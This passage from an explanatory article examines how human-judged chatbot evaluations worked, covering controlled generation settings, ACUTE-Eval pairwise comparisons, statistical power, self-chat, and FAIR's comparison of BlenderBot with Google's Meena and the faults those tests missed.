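Each feature is a number that describes the word. To control specificity, the researchers used the word's rareness, which they calculated as log(R/c) and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. R is the number of replies in the dataset, and c is the number of replies that contain the word. A positive weight makes rare words more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely.

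The weight has to be set carefully, because high values produce nonsense. When a person said they were studying law, the chatbot with a weight of 0 replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it also asked how long they had been studying. At 7 it replied "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a string of rare words from several languages.

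| Property | How the researchers measured it | Method in the human tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Words and two-word phrases the chatbot had already used | Weighted decoding |
| Specificity | Rareness of the words | Both |
| Response-relatedness | Similarity in meaning to the partner's last message | Weighted decoding |
| Question-asking | Share of messages with a question mark | Conditional training |

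Neither method worked well for every property. Conditional training could not teach the model to avoid repetition, because the human conversations it learned from contained too few repetitive messages. Weighted decoding controlled questions poorly because it works word by word. Discouraging "how" also discouraged sentences such as "I'm learning how to knit", and encouraging question words could produce "What???????".

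### Which changes raised the scores

Over 100 crowdworkers rated each version after a six-turn chat. See and colleagues measured engagingness using the same question as ConvAI2, with answers from "Not at all" to "A lot". They measured humanness by asking "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?", with answers from "Definitely a bot" to "Definitely a human". Six further questions covered interestingness, listening, fluency, making sense, repetition and how much the chatbot had tried to get to know the worker. No question covered whether the chatbot's statements were true or safe.

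The table shows the scores after calibration, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

| Chatbot | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition and rarer words | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| Less repetition and more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Stricter limits on repetition | 2.97 | 2.62 |
| Human partner | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition made the biggest difference. Without controls, 47% of the chatbot's two-word phrases had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. Weighted decoding brought this below 1%, which accounted for most of the improvement in engagingness and nearly all of the improvement in humanness. The stricter version, which also stopped the chatbot from repeating phrases within a message or copying them from its partner, had the highest humanness score of all 28 versions.

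Asking more questions further raised engagingness but not humanness. The most engaging version asked a question in 66% of its messages, compared with 50% before the adjustment and 29% for people. This seems to contradict the explanation for Hugging Face's defeat. Only 12% of workers said that a version with a question in over 99% of its messages asked too many, though its engagingness fell to 2.74.

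A possible explanation is that the kind of question matters more than the number. Dinan and colleagues suggest that questions make a chat feel disjointed especially when they don't relate to what came before. Abigail See, lead author on the study of 28 settings, writes in a blog post that the question-asking version often commented on the last message and asked a question in the same turn. Neither study tested this explanation directly. See and colleagues add that constant questions may annoy people more in real life than in a task where strangers are told to get to know each other.

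Using rarer words made the chatbot more engaging up to a point, and scores were highest when it used them about as often as people do. When the weight favouring rare words was 8, twice the best setting, the engagingness score fell to 2.39 because many of the messages no longer made sense. Strongly favouring common words lowered it almost as much, to 2.41.

The attempt to make replies more relevant failed. See and colleagues read 100 examples and picked a setting whose replies seemed less likely to ignore the other person. Crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener than the unadjusted one (3.13 against 3.21) and less human (2.40 against 2.62). It also used more unusual words and made less sense. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers minded slightly odd replies more than the researchers did, and minded bland, unrelated ones less.

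### Enjoyable without seeming human

The most engaging version scored 2.99 and human partners scored 3.04, a difference well within the uncertainty. On humanness, the same version scored 2.35 and human partners scored 3.35. On that scale, 2 means "Probably a bot" and 3 means "Probably a human", so workers could often tell they were talking to a bot and still enjoyed the chat. See describes one chat that the worker rated 3 out of 4 for enjoyment and 1 out of 4 for humanness.

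This was early evidence that ratings of engagingness and humanness can diverge, and Adiwardana and colleagues cited it the following year when they presented Google's Meena. A laboratory that measured only engagingness would have counted the extra questions as progress and might have concluded that its chatbot was nearly as good as a person, even though the questions did not improve its humanness rating, which remained far below a person's.

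However, the human engagingness score may have been easy to match. A score of 3 means that workers enjoyed the chat "somewhat", and they gave one another roughly that score. See suspects that crowdworkers who are paid to chat while playing an invented character are less engaging than people who chat for fun, and perhaps poor judges of whether a conversation is engaging, though she did not test this. If she is right, the chatbot's matching their score over six turns is much less impressive than matching people who chat for fun would be.

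Comparisons with ConvAI2 need similar caution, because human partners scored 3.48 there and 3.04 here on the same question. Before calibration, the most engaging version of See and colleagues' chatbot scored 3.07, and the ConvAI2 winner, Lost in Conversation, scored about 3.1. See and colleagues call this only a rough indication of similar quality, but it suggests that simple controls can make up for a lot of training data, since their chatbot was pre-trained on 79 million words and the winner on about 985 million. Calibrated scores don't allow a better comparison, because they depend on the other ratings in the same study.

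### A difference the ratings barely registered

See and colleagues had expected rarer words to make the chatbot more interesting, but the interestingness ratings barely changed. The version with less repetition scored 2.84, and the versions with rarer words scored at most 2.94. So the researchers showed crowdworkers two finished chats side by side, one from each chatbot, and asked which speaker was more interesting. After removing careless workers, they had about 300 judgements for each comparison.

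| Version with rarer words | Interestingness rating (1 to 4) | Share of comparisons won against the version with less repetition only |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, weight 6 | 2.93 | 84.1% |
| Weighted decoding, weight 4 | 2.94 | 75.5% |
| Conditional training, setting 7 | 2.81 | 56.2% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The version that won 56% of its comparisons had scored slightly lower than its opponent in the ratings. Workers most often explained their choice by saying that the speaker gave more information.

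See and colleagues offer two explanations. Interestingness is subjective, so workers may use the scale too differently for calibration to correct. They may also have rated the task instead of the chatbot, since small talk between two invented characters can only be so interesting. Comparing two chats from the same task side by side makes the difference between the speakers easier to notice. Li and colleagues later used such comparisons to re-rank several of these chatbots alongside the leading ConvAI2 entries.

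## ACUTE-Eval: comparing two whole conversations

Later in 2019, Li and two other FAIR researchers turned the side-by-side test of interestingness used by See's team into a general method called ACUTE-Eval. Two of the three had worked with See. The judge reads a whole conversation from each of two chatbots and picks one chatbot, whereas the older comparisons showed only single replies.

### From saved chats to a count of wins

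To compare chatbot A with chatbot B, researchers first collect conversations between each chatbot and people, or reuse saved ones. Other crowdworkers then judge the chatbots, each time seeing one of A's chats next to one of B's. The two chatbots' messages appear in different colours and the humans' messages in grey, because the judges are supposed to ignore how well the humans talked.

The judge answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", by picking one of the two speakers. The judge cannot choose a tie. Li and colleagues strongly encouraged judges to add a short reason for each choice, and discarded the work of anyone who never gave one.

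As a check, the researchers first showed each judge a conversation between two people and a conversation between a person and a weak chatbot. If a judge didn't pick the human, they removed all of that judge's answers. They found that one such check balanced cost and noise reasonably well, but a worker who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing it.

The researchers also limited how many judgements each worker could make. In a study with 28 pairs of chatbots, for example, the limit was 28. Early trials had shown that such limits were important for getting the same result twice. No two workers judged the same pair of conversations, and when there were enough conversations, each one appeared only once.

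To check the procedure, Li and colleagues put the same chatbot on both sides of the comparison, once each for engagingness, interestingness and humanness. All three results were close to 50–50, so judges had no strong bias toward the left or the right.

According to instructions that Smith and colleagues later published, researchers using ParlAI's version of the task could change one setting to choose among ready-made questions on engagingness, humanness and interestingness, none of which is about truth or safety.

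Other researchers could repeat the procedure. In *LEGOEval*, Yu Li (not Margaret Li, who led the work on ACUTE-Eval), Arnold and colleagues (2021) re-ran one of FAIR's later tests, which compared BlenderBot with Google's Meena. They collected 114 judgements, and BlenderBot won 72% on engagingness and 68% on humanness, compared with 75% and 65% in FAIR's test. With so few judgements, each of the new figures has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so such a close match was partly luck.

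### How many wins are enough

Once the judgements are in, the researchers count the wins and check whether chance could explain the result. Suppose that A wins w of n judgements, and that this is more than half. If judges had no preference, each judgement would be a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from w to n,

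where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n judgements. This is a two-sided binomial test, and the result is significant if p is below 0.05.

Roller and colleagues collected roughly 140 judgements for each of their early comparisons between versions of BlenderBot. With exactly 140 judgements, A needs 83 wins, or 59.3%, for p to fall below 0.05. With 83 wins p is 0.034, and with 82 it is just over 0.05.

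In one of those comparisons, Roller and colleagues tested a rule that stops the chatbot from repeating any run of three words from its own reply or from earlier in the conversation. The version with the rule won 59% to 41%, a difference they reported as not significant. If there were exactly 140 judgements, one more win would have made the difference significant. They kept the rule anyway, noting that other studies had also found an improvement.

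The test can also miss a real difference. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. Suppose that judges really do prefer A 57% of the time. The probability that A gets the 83 wins it needs is

power = Σ C(140, k) × 0.57ᵏ × 0.43¹⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 83 to 140,

which comes to 0.32. Researchers who ran this test would miss the difference about two times in three.

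If the true preference for A is 57%, the smallest number of judgements that gives 80% power, a common target, is 407. A has to win at least 224 of them, or 55%, for the result to be significant. With 400 judgements the power is 77.6%.

| True preference for A | Judgements needed for 80% power | Power with 140 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 800 | 18% |
| 57% | 407 | 32% |
| 60% | about 200 | 60% |
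| 65% | about 90 | 93% |

Halving the distance from 50% makes the required number of judgements about four times as large. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for 90% power, n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from 50%. For a 57% preference, δ is 0.07 and n is about 537. Lee argues that when a human evaluation finds no clear winner, it is often because there were too few judgements, and that researchers shouldn't conclude that the models are equally good.

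Small tests also exaggerate the differences they find. With 140 judgements, A has to win at least 59.3% of them for the result to be significant, so if the true preference is 57%, every significant result in A's favour will overstate it.

These calculations assume that the judgements are independent, which is only roughly true here. Most of the chatbots Li and colleagues compared had 100 saved chats each, so a test with 140 judgements would have to use some chats more than once. One unusually dull chat could then make its chatbot lose several comparisons. Lee points out that such dependence makes real differences harder to detect than the formulas predict.

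### Choosing the questions

Because a question's wording affects the answers, Li and colleagues tried 13 questions about four qualities and kept the ones on which workers agreed most. They hand-picked one pair of conversations for PersonaChat and another for Wizard of Wikipedia. To make the difference clear, each pair had one conversation between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot. About 20 workers answered each question, and agreement was the share who gave the more popular answer.

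| Quality | Wording with the most agreement | | Wording with the least agreement | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | 87.5% | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" | 82.5% |
| Interestingness | If one speaker is interesting and one is boring, which is more interesting? | 86.7% | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |
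| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | 76.9% | If one speaker is a human and one is a bot, which is the human? | 71.4% |
| Knowledge | If one speaker is more knowledgeable and one more ignorant, which is more knowledgeable? | 100% | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" | 85.0% |

(For humanness, "Which speaker sounds more like a real person?" tied for first place.)

Li and colleagues conclude that phrasing matters, citing the gap between 69.6% and 86.7% for interestingness. But with 20 judges per question, that gap is about three people. If two wordings were equally clear, chance would produce a gap that wide about a third of the time. The gaps for engagingness and humanness are smaller. The experiment gives some reason to avoid asking who is more boring, but it can't show that the winning questions are better than the runners-up.

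More basically, judges can agree for a reason unrelated to the question. Both weak chatbots repeated themselves a lot, so a judge could get the expected answer to almost any of the 13 questions by picking the speaker who repeated less. Most judges might also have picked the human if asked which speaker had better taste in music, but their agreement wouldn't make that question a good measure of musical taste.

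Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that workers interpret a question as intended. They say high agreement makes a shared interpretation more likely, but researchers must still judge for themselves what the question measures. A stronger test would have compared, for example, a dull speaker who was obviously human with an entertaining one who was obviously a bot. A good humanness question and a good engagingness question should then produce opposite answers.

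The main experiments provide some evidence that the questions measure different things. Lost in Conversation, the winner of ConvAI2, won 68% of its comparisons against See and colleagues' less repetitive chatbot on engagingness, but only 53% on humanness and 52% on interestingness. If judges had simply been picking the better speaker overall, these figures should have been closer together.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had experienced annotators compare pairs of whole conversations on eight qualities, including engagingness, consistency and informativeness. Judgements of these qualities gave more overlapping information about a conversation's overall quality than labels for specific behaviours in each message, such as contradicting oneself or ignoring the user. When Smith and colleagues asked workers to choose between two replies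 during a chat, the win rates changed little from one question to another.

The knowledge question had the highest agreement, yet it illustrates the problem well. Li and colleagues used it to compare four chatbots from the Wizard of Wikipedia project. Two of them selected replies that people had written, one with access to Wikipedia and one without. The one with access won 49% of the comparisons between them, so Wikipedia made no visible difference. Judges even chose the chatbot without access over human speakers 52% of the time.

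A likely explanation is that people with Wikipedia in front of them wrote many of the stored replies, so the chatbot could sound well informed without looking anything up. The judges compared only how knowledgeable the speakers seemed and were not asked to check facts.

### Seven chatbots and human speakers in order

The main test covered seven chatbots built for the PersonaChat task. Lost in Conversation, Hugging Face and the organisers' baseline came from ConvAI2. Three others were versions by See and colleagues with less repetition. One of these also asked more questions, and another also used rarer words.

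The seventh was Polyencoder, a newer model that Jason Weston, one of ACUTE-Eval's creators, had helped develop. Polyencoder and the ConvAI2 baseline were retrieval models, which chose their replies from a stored collection. The other five were generative models, which wrote their own.

Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots and human speakers on engagingness, testing all 28 possible pairs. The table lists the eight from best to worst.

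| Speaker | Wins against the speaker one place below | Losses to human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 53% | – |
| Polyencoder | 53% | 53% |
| Lost in Conversation | 52% | 65% |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 55% | 52% |
| Hugging Face | 51% | 64% |
| Less repetition, more questions | 57% | 71% |
| ConvAI2 baseline | 50% | 60% |
| Less repetition | – | 67% |

No speaker had a losing record against anyone ranked lower, so there were no cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The ranking also broadly matched the published ratings. This is good evidence that the judges were responding to real differences between the speakers, because random choices would be very unlikely to produce such consistent results.

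The evidence for each speaker's exact rank is much weaker. Most speakers with adjacent ranks were nearly tied, and a win rate of 53% would need more than 1,000 judgements to be significant. With 28 tests at the 5% level, one or two would probably come out significant by chance even if all the speakers were equally good.

Li and colleagues call it surprising that Polyencoder beat all the generative chatbots, since researchers had mostly been working on generative ones. Its win rates against them ranged from 53% against Lost in Conversation to 69% against the version with less repetition. The two retrieval chatbots in the Wizard of Wikipedia tests also beat both generative ones on engagingness, winning between 63% and 79% of comparisons.

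Polyencoder's result shows that a retrieval chatbot could be at least as engaging as the best generative ones of 2019, but it doesn't show that retrieval was the reason. Polyencoder was also a large model pre-trained on Reddit, and the ConvAI2 baseline, which used retrieval without pre-training, came second from last.

In See and colleagues' study, workers who had just talked to the chatbot that asked more questions found it about as engaging as human partners, but ACUTE-Eval judges preferred the human 71% of the time.

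One reason may be that direct comparison reveals differences that a four-point scale hides. Another may be that the judges only read the conversations. Someone talking to a chatbot may enjoy being asked about their hobbies, while someone reading the transcript mostly notices the repeated questions. Smith and colleagues also note that it may be harder to judge a conversation without having taken part in it. If the second explanation is right, ACUTE-Eval measures how appealing a chatbot is to readers, which may differ from how much people enjoy talking to it.

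### When a chatbot talks to itself

Collecting human-bot chats was slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues also tried self-chat. One chatbot plays both speakers, so nobody has to talk to it, and human judges compare the result with another chatbot's self-chat in the usual way. *Spot The Bot* (2020) says the practice was becoming more common because it was cheap, and adds that talking to a chatbot while evaluating it is mentally demanding.

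Li and colleagues repeated all 28 comparisons with self-chats, using conversations between two people for the human side. All seven chatbots except Hugging Face came out in the same order as before.

| Opponent | Hugging Face's win rate in human-bot chats | Hugging Face's win rate in self-chats |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition | 54% | 42% |
| ConvAI2 baseline | 55% | 26% |
| Less repetition, more questions | 51% | 25% |
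| Less repetition, rarer words | 45% | 19% |
| Lost in Conversation | 46% | 19% |
| Polyencoder | 43% | 18% |
| Human | 36% | 19% |

Hugging Face fell from fourth among the chatbots to last. Li and colleagues found that its conversations with itself quickly broke down and no longer looked natural, which didn't happen when it talked to people.

They don't explain why, but a human partner can change the subject or ignore a strange reply, whereas a copy of the chatbot is likely to respond in kind. *ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) has different chatbots talk to each other instead. *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Kishinami and colleagues, 2022) cites *ChatMatch* for the observation that chatbots tend to repeat themselves when they talk to very similar systems.

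Sato and colleagues also measured how much the choice of partner matters. They ranked 11 chatbots with an automatic scoring program and compared the results with a ranking based on human ratings of human-bot chats. The correlation was 0.77 when the program scored self-chats and 0.85 when it scored chats with other chatbots. The difference is small for a sample of 11 chatbots, and the study isn't a direct test of ACUTE-Eval because a program did the scoring. But the result fits the idea that a chatbot shows less of its ability when it talks to itself.

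Human partners can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a person asked a chatbot about its hobby. The chatbot mentioned playing the drums, the person replied only "Why?", and the chatbot said it was just something it had always done. The same model had a livelier conversation about writing and literature when its partner was another chatbot. But real users do ask blunt questions, so a good evaluation should probably include them.

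Li and colleagues also worried that a powerful model could simply repeat conversations from its training data in self-chat. They checked how often a message and its reply both came straight from the training set. For Polyencoder, this was less than 1% of pairs. The highest figure was about 10%, for the chatbot that asked more questions, because it opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting and answer.

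### Whether comparisons beat ratings

Li and colleagues say ACUTE-Eval can detect differences that ratings miss. To test this, they counted the statistically significant differences under each method, using only pairs for which earlier papers had published ratings.

| Question | Pairs with known ratings | Significant with ratings | Significant with ACUTE-Eval, human-bot chats | Significant with ACUTE-Eval, self-chats |
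|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, PersonaChat | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Interestingness, PersonaChat | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Humanness, PersonaChat | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Engagingness, Wizard of Wikipedia | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |

ACUTE-Eval did better than ratings in three of the four rows. The exception was the row that combined the question FAIR relied on most with the standard human-bot set-up, where ACUTE-Eval found three significant differences and ratings found five. On that question, ACUTE-Eval did better only with self-chat.

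The self-chat figure of nine out of nine is less impressive than it looks, because it counts significant results even when they contradict what people thought after talking to the chatbots. This seems to have happened with at least one of the nine pairs, Hugging Face and the ConvAI2 baseline. Crowdworkers at ConvAI2 had rated Hugging Face higher, and it also won 55% of the ACUTE-Eval comparisons based on human-bot chats, but it lost 74% of those based on self-chat.

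Counts like these also depend on how many judgements each method had. Li and colleagues compared the methods more fairly on two versions of See and colleagues' chatbot, one that repeated itself less and one that also used rarer words. They drew judgements at random and calculated the chance of a significant result for a given number of hours of paid work. Ratings did not reach significance, but both forms of ACUTE-Eval did, and self-chat needed fewer hours.

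This supports the claim for that pair, where the version with rarer words won 66% of comparisons that used human-bot chats and 73% of those that used self-chats. It doesn't establish the claim for other pairs, and when Smith and colleagues later compared several methods on the same chatbots, they found that none was best overall.

Because of the Hugging Face result, Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise caution in interpreting it. Following this approach the next year, Roller and colleagues used self-chats and only the engagingness question to choose between many versions of BlenderBot, and saved the more expensive human-bot chats for the best ones.

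## BlenderBot against Meena, 2020

FAIR released BlenderBot in April 2020, three months after Google presented Meena. The two chatbots were similar in size and design. FAIR used ACUTE-Eval to compare them, asking judges which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, and 75% of the judgements favoured BlenderBot. FAIR had already used the same question to choose BlenderBot's settings, so it had tuned the chatbot to the preferences of similar judges before the comparison.

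### How Google measured Meena

Meena has 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To evaluate it, Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" both makes sense and is specific.

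The final score, which Google calls SSA, is the average of two percentages:

SSA = (share of replies that are sensible + share that are specific) / 2.

When people chatted with each other, 97% of their messages were sensible and 75% were specific, which gives a sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) of 86%. Meena scored 79%, and two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%. Including specificity stops a chatbot from earning a high score with safe, vague replies. According to Google Research's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, chatbots give these much more often than people do, because vague replies suit many different messages.

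Adiwardana and colleagues treat SSA as a stand-in for how human a chatbot seems. When they asked workers directly whether replies looked human, SSA accounted for 96% of the variation in the answers between chatbots. But SSA doesn't measure empathy, and it covers only one reply at a time. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed to keep users coming back, scored only 31%, although volunteers reported that it showed empathy and personality. The test conditions also put XiaoIce at a disadvantage, since most of the volunteers shared one account. A chatbot's SSA therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether people like talking to it or would want to continue.

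### How FAIR chose BlenderBot's settings

Roller and colleagues built BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The middle one roughly copied Meena's architecture. They pre-trained all three on Reddit discussions, using 1.5 billion comments for the larger two, and then fine-tuned them on FAIR's four crowdworker datasets.

FAIR's researchers mostly used beam search to turn the chatbot's word probabilities into replies. Beam search builds several possible replies at once. At each step, it tries adding every possible next word to each unfinished reply and keeps only the most probable results, usually ten in FAIR's trials. This tends to produce short replies, partly because each extra word makes the whole reply less probable.

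To counter this, Roller and colleagues prevented the chatbot from ending a reply before it reached a minimum number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They tested the rule on the 2.7-billion-parameter version using self-chats and collected about 140 judgements of engagingness for each comparison.

| Minimum length of a reply | Win rate against no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
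| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |
| 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens, chosen for each reply | 69% |
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens, chosen for each reply | 81% |

For the last two rows, a second model estimated how long a person's next message would be and set the minimum length accordingly. This made the lengths vary more naturally but complicated the system. FAIR chose a fixed minimum of 20.

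Roller and colleagues say that a chatbot whose replies are too long seems to waffle and not listen. These trials don't show that, because a minimum reply length of 40 tokens did almost exactly as well as a minimum of 20.

Most of the other choices made no significant difference.

| FAIR's choice | Alternative | Win rate of FAIR's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with 10 unfinished replies | Only 1 | 55% |
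| Beam search with 10 unfinished replies | 30 | 58% |
| Beam search with 10 unfinished replies | Write 20 replies at random and send the most probable, as Meena did | 48% |
| Beam search with 10 unfinished replies | Pick each word at random from the 40 likeliest | 50% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 90 million parameters | 57% |

Judges did, however, significantly prefer the fine-tuned chatbot to one that had learned only from Reddit. For the settings in the table, 140 judgements are often too few to detect a real preference of 55% or 57%, so the trials are weak evidence that these choices don't matter. They do show that none of these settings had nearly as large an effect as the length rule.

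The rule may have changed which type of chatbot did better. Without it, the smallest BlenderBot lost 67% of its self-chat comparisons with a retrieval chatbot. With the rule, it won 71% of comparisons based on chats with people. Roller and colleagues attributed the reversal mainly to the longer replies, though the change from self-chats to human partners could also have contributed.

### The result

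For the final test, crowdworkers had 100 chats with each version of BlenderBot. The worker opened each chat with "Hi!", and it ran for at least 14 turns, seven from each side. For comparison, FAIR used two sets of chats that Google had published, one between Meena and people and the other between pairs of people.

| Chatbot | Engagingness, wins against Meena | Humanness, wins against Meena | Engagingness, wins against people |
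|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| BlenderBot, 9.4 billion | 67% | 66% | 45% |
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| 2.7 billion, Reddit training only | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| 2.7 billion, no minimum length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| Meena | – | – | 28% |

The 2.7-billion-parameter version beat Meena by a statistically significant margin on both questions, and judges chose it about as often as they chose people. Without the length rule, it only tied with Meena on engagingness, and judges chose people over it 79% of the time.

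The versions with and without the rule are the same trained model, so they have the same perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what people write. Google found that lower perplexity went with higher human scores, but it compared versions of Meena that all chose their words in the same way. When FAIR changed only how the model chose words, its win rate against people rose from 21% to 49%. The largest BlenderBot had lower perplexity than the middle one but did worse on engagingness. In Roller and colleagues' direct comparison, the middle one won 56% of the time, and they don't know why.

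Two later studies support the win over Meena. Yu Li and colleagues re-ran the comparison and got win rates close to FAIR's. The only new chats they describe are 20 with the smallest BlenderBot, so they seem to have reused FAIR's and Google's chats here. If so, their result shows that new judges agreed with FAIR's, but not that new conversations would have led to the same result.

Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, collected 50 new conversations per chatbot. They tested a version of BlenderBot that could also discuss pictures, but the test chats contained none. It beat Meena 63% to 37% on engagingness and 64% to 36% on humanness. The engagingness result was lower than the 75% FAIR originally reported for BlenderBot against Meena. When the new version was compared directly with the original BlenderBot, neither had a significant advantage.

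### How much of the win was length

With the minimum-length rule, BlenderBot's replies averaged 21.3 tokens, so it usually stopped soon after reaching the minimum. Without the rule, they averaged 9.5 tokens, close to Meena's 10.4. People chatting with each other averaged 18.0.

The rule also affected how much people wrote to the chatbot. Workers wrote an average of 16.3 tokens per message to BlenderBot with the rule and 11.3 without it, while Meena's partners wrote 8.2. Roller and colleagues see this as a sign of engagement, since typing takes effort, but people may also copy the length of the messages they get. The judges read both sides of the conversation. They were told to judge only the chatbot, but a talkative partner may well have made it look better.

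A longer reply can be better because it has room for both a detail and a question. But judges might also reward length for its own sake, and a chatbot tuned on their votes would then learn to pad its replies.

Shuster and colleagues added the same 20-token minimum reply length to Microsoft's DialoGPT. Its win rate against their chatbot rose from 17% to 29% on engagingness and from 33% to 40% on humanness. The minimum therefore helped a quite different model too, but DialoGPT still lost most comparisons with a chatbot that had the same minimum. Fine-tuning, training data and size presumably account for much of the remaining gap.

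None of this separates useful detail from padding. To do that, researchers would need to show judges replies with the same content at different lengths. There is some evidence on each side. When Smith and colleagues asked workers to explain their choices, those who picked the version with the rule often wrote "detailed" as well as "longer". But *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of language models in several languages, found that human judges still slightly favoured the longer of two answers.

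### Objections to using Google's published chats

Saved chats made the comparison possible, but different people had talked to the two chatbots, under different conditions. According to Roller and colleagues, Google employees had chatted with Meena and knew which chatbot they were talking to, since some opened with "Hi Meena!" Adiwardana and colleagues instead say that crowdworkers chatted with Meena, and that company volunteers took part only in the conversations between people and in those with Mitsuku and XiaoIce.

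Both accounts agree that Meena's partners knew they were talking to a chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues note that people who know this occasionally say odd things to test the chatbot's limits. In one of their examples, a person told Meena to imagine a predatory bird loose in an empty office. Such messages are harder to answer than a stranger's questions about hobbies. If they were more common in Meena's chats than in BlenderBot's, the comparison was unfair to Meena, but no one has measured whether they were.

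The published set was also incomplete, because Google had removed some toxic conversations, and FAIR dropped some of its own for a similar reason.

The two laboratories also had different aims. Google tried to make Meena's replies sensible and specific, and Meena did better against BlenderBot on humanness than on engagingness. FAIR picked BlenderBot's length rule by asking crowdworkers whom they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, then used the same question in the final test. The final test used new chats, so FAIR had not simply chosen the version that happened to win. But any preference the crowdworkers shared, such as one for longer replies, would have guided FAIR's choice of rule and then helped BlenderBot in the final test.

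### Which people BlenderBot matched

The study's most striking figure, BlenderBot's 49% against people, depends a good deal on who the people were. The human chats came from 21 Google employees who had volunteered and knew they were talking to another person. Roller and colleagues suspect that coworkers have richer conversations than strangers, so to check, they added conversations between crowdworkers from the Blended Skill Talk dataset.

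| Comparison on engagingness | Result |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot against Google employees | 49% to 51% |
| BlenderBot against crowdworkers | 56% to 44% |
| Google employees against crowdworkers | 56% to 44% |

BlenderBot's lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. Still, FAIR could have reported that BlenderBot was slightly better or slightly worse than people, depending on which saved chats it used.

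The comparison with people also covered only engagingness. See and colleagues' earlier study of 28 chatbot settings had found that a chatbot could nearly match people on engagingness but remain far behind on humanness. BlenderBot may have had the same gap, which the 49% result would not reveal.

### Faults that the chats hid

Roller and colleagues write that they are not nearly as close to solving open-ended conversation as their chatbot's near-human score would suggest. They describe the chatbot's faults and explain why the judges missed them.

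BlenderBot relied heavily on stock phrases. In its 100 chats with crowdworkers, it wrote "do you have" 110 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times, compared with 6 and 0 times in the same number of messages between people. But a judge saw only one of BlenderBot's chats at a time, and asking a stranger about hobbies is normal. Someone who talked to BlenderBot every evening would soon have noticed the repetition.

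FAIR tried to fix this with a method called unlikelihood training. Ordinary training raises the probability of the word that a person actually wrote. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of words that would continue an overused phrase. For each word, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log p(w) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where w is the word the person wrote, c stands for each of the words to discourage, and α sets the strength of the penalty. FAIR used an α of 0.25.

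The method reduced uses of "do you have" to 60 and "have any hobbies" to 22. But the retrained chatbot won only 64% of its engagingness comparisons with Meena, compared with 75% for the original. It did better on humanness, winning 70% of comparisons against the original's 65%. Roller and colleagues think the improvement in engagingness can't be detected in short chats.

BlenderBot also tended to agree with whatever people told it about themselves. If you said you had a dog, it was likely to say that it had one too and loved walking it, and it often liked the same bands as you. This is pleasant in a first conversation, and no judge could see that it had claimed different pets and tastes with other people. FAIR had given the chatbot a persona, but two sentences were too short to cover every detail of a character's life. Roller and colleagues suggest asking judges whether a chatbot keeps to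 its persona, since this copying was unlikely to lower its scores on the existing questions.

BlenderBot sometimes contradicted itself, or asked what pets you had after you had told it about your dog. Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers mark faults in each reply as they chatted, and the workers marked 3.37% of BlenderBot's replies as contradictions. If such errors occur at random, about one in five chats with seven replies would contain one, as would more than four in five chats with 50 replies. The real figure for long chats could be higher, because the chatbot would have made more statements it could contradict.

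Part of the problem was memory. BlenderBot could process only the last 128 tokens of a conversation. An exchange of one message each averaged about 38 tokens, so this covered little more than the last three exchanges, and the start of a seven-exchange chat was lost by the end. Roller and colleagues add that BlenderBot sometimes asked questions its partner had already answered even when the answer was within those 128 tokens, because it failed to make the connection. It also kept nothing from one conversation to the next, but this did not affect the test, where every chat was with a stranger.

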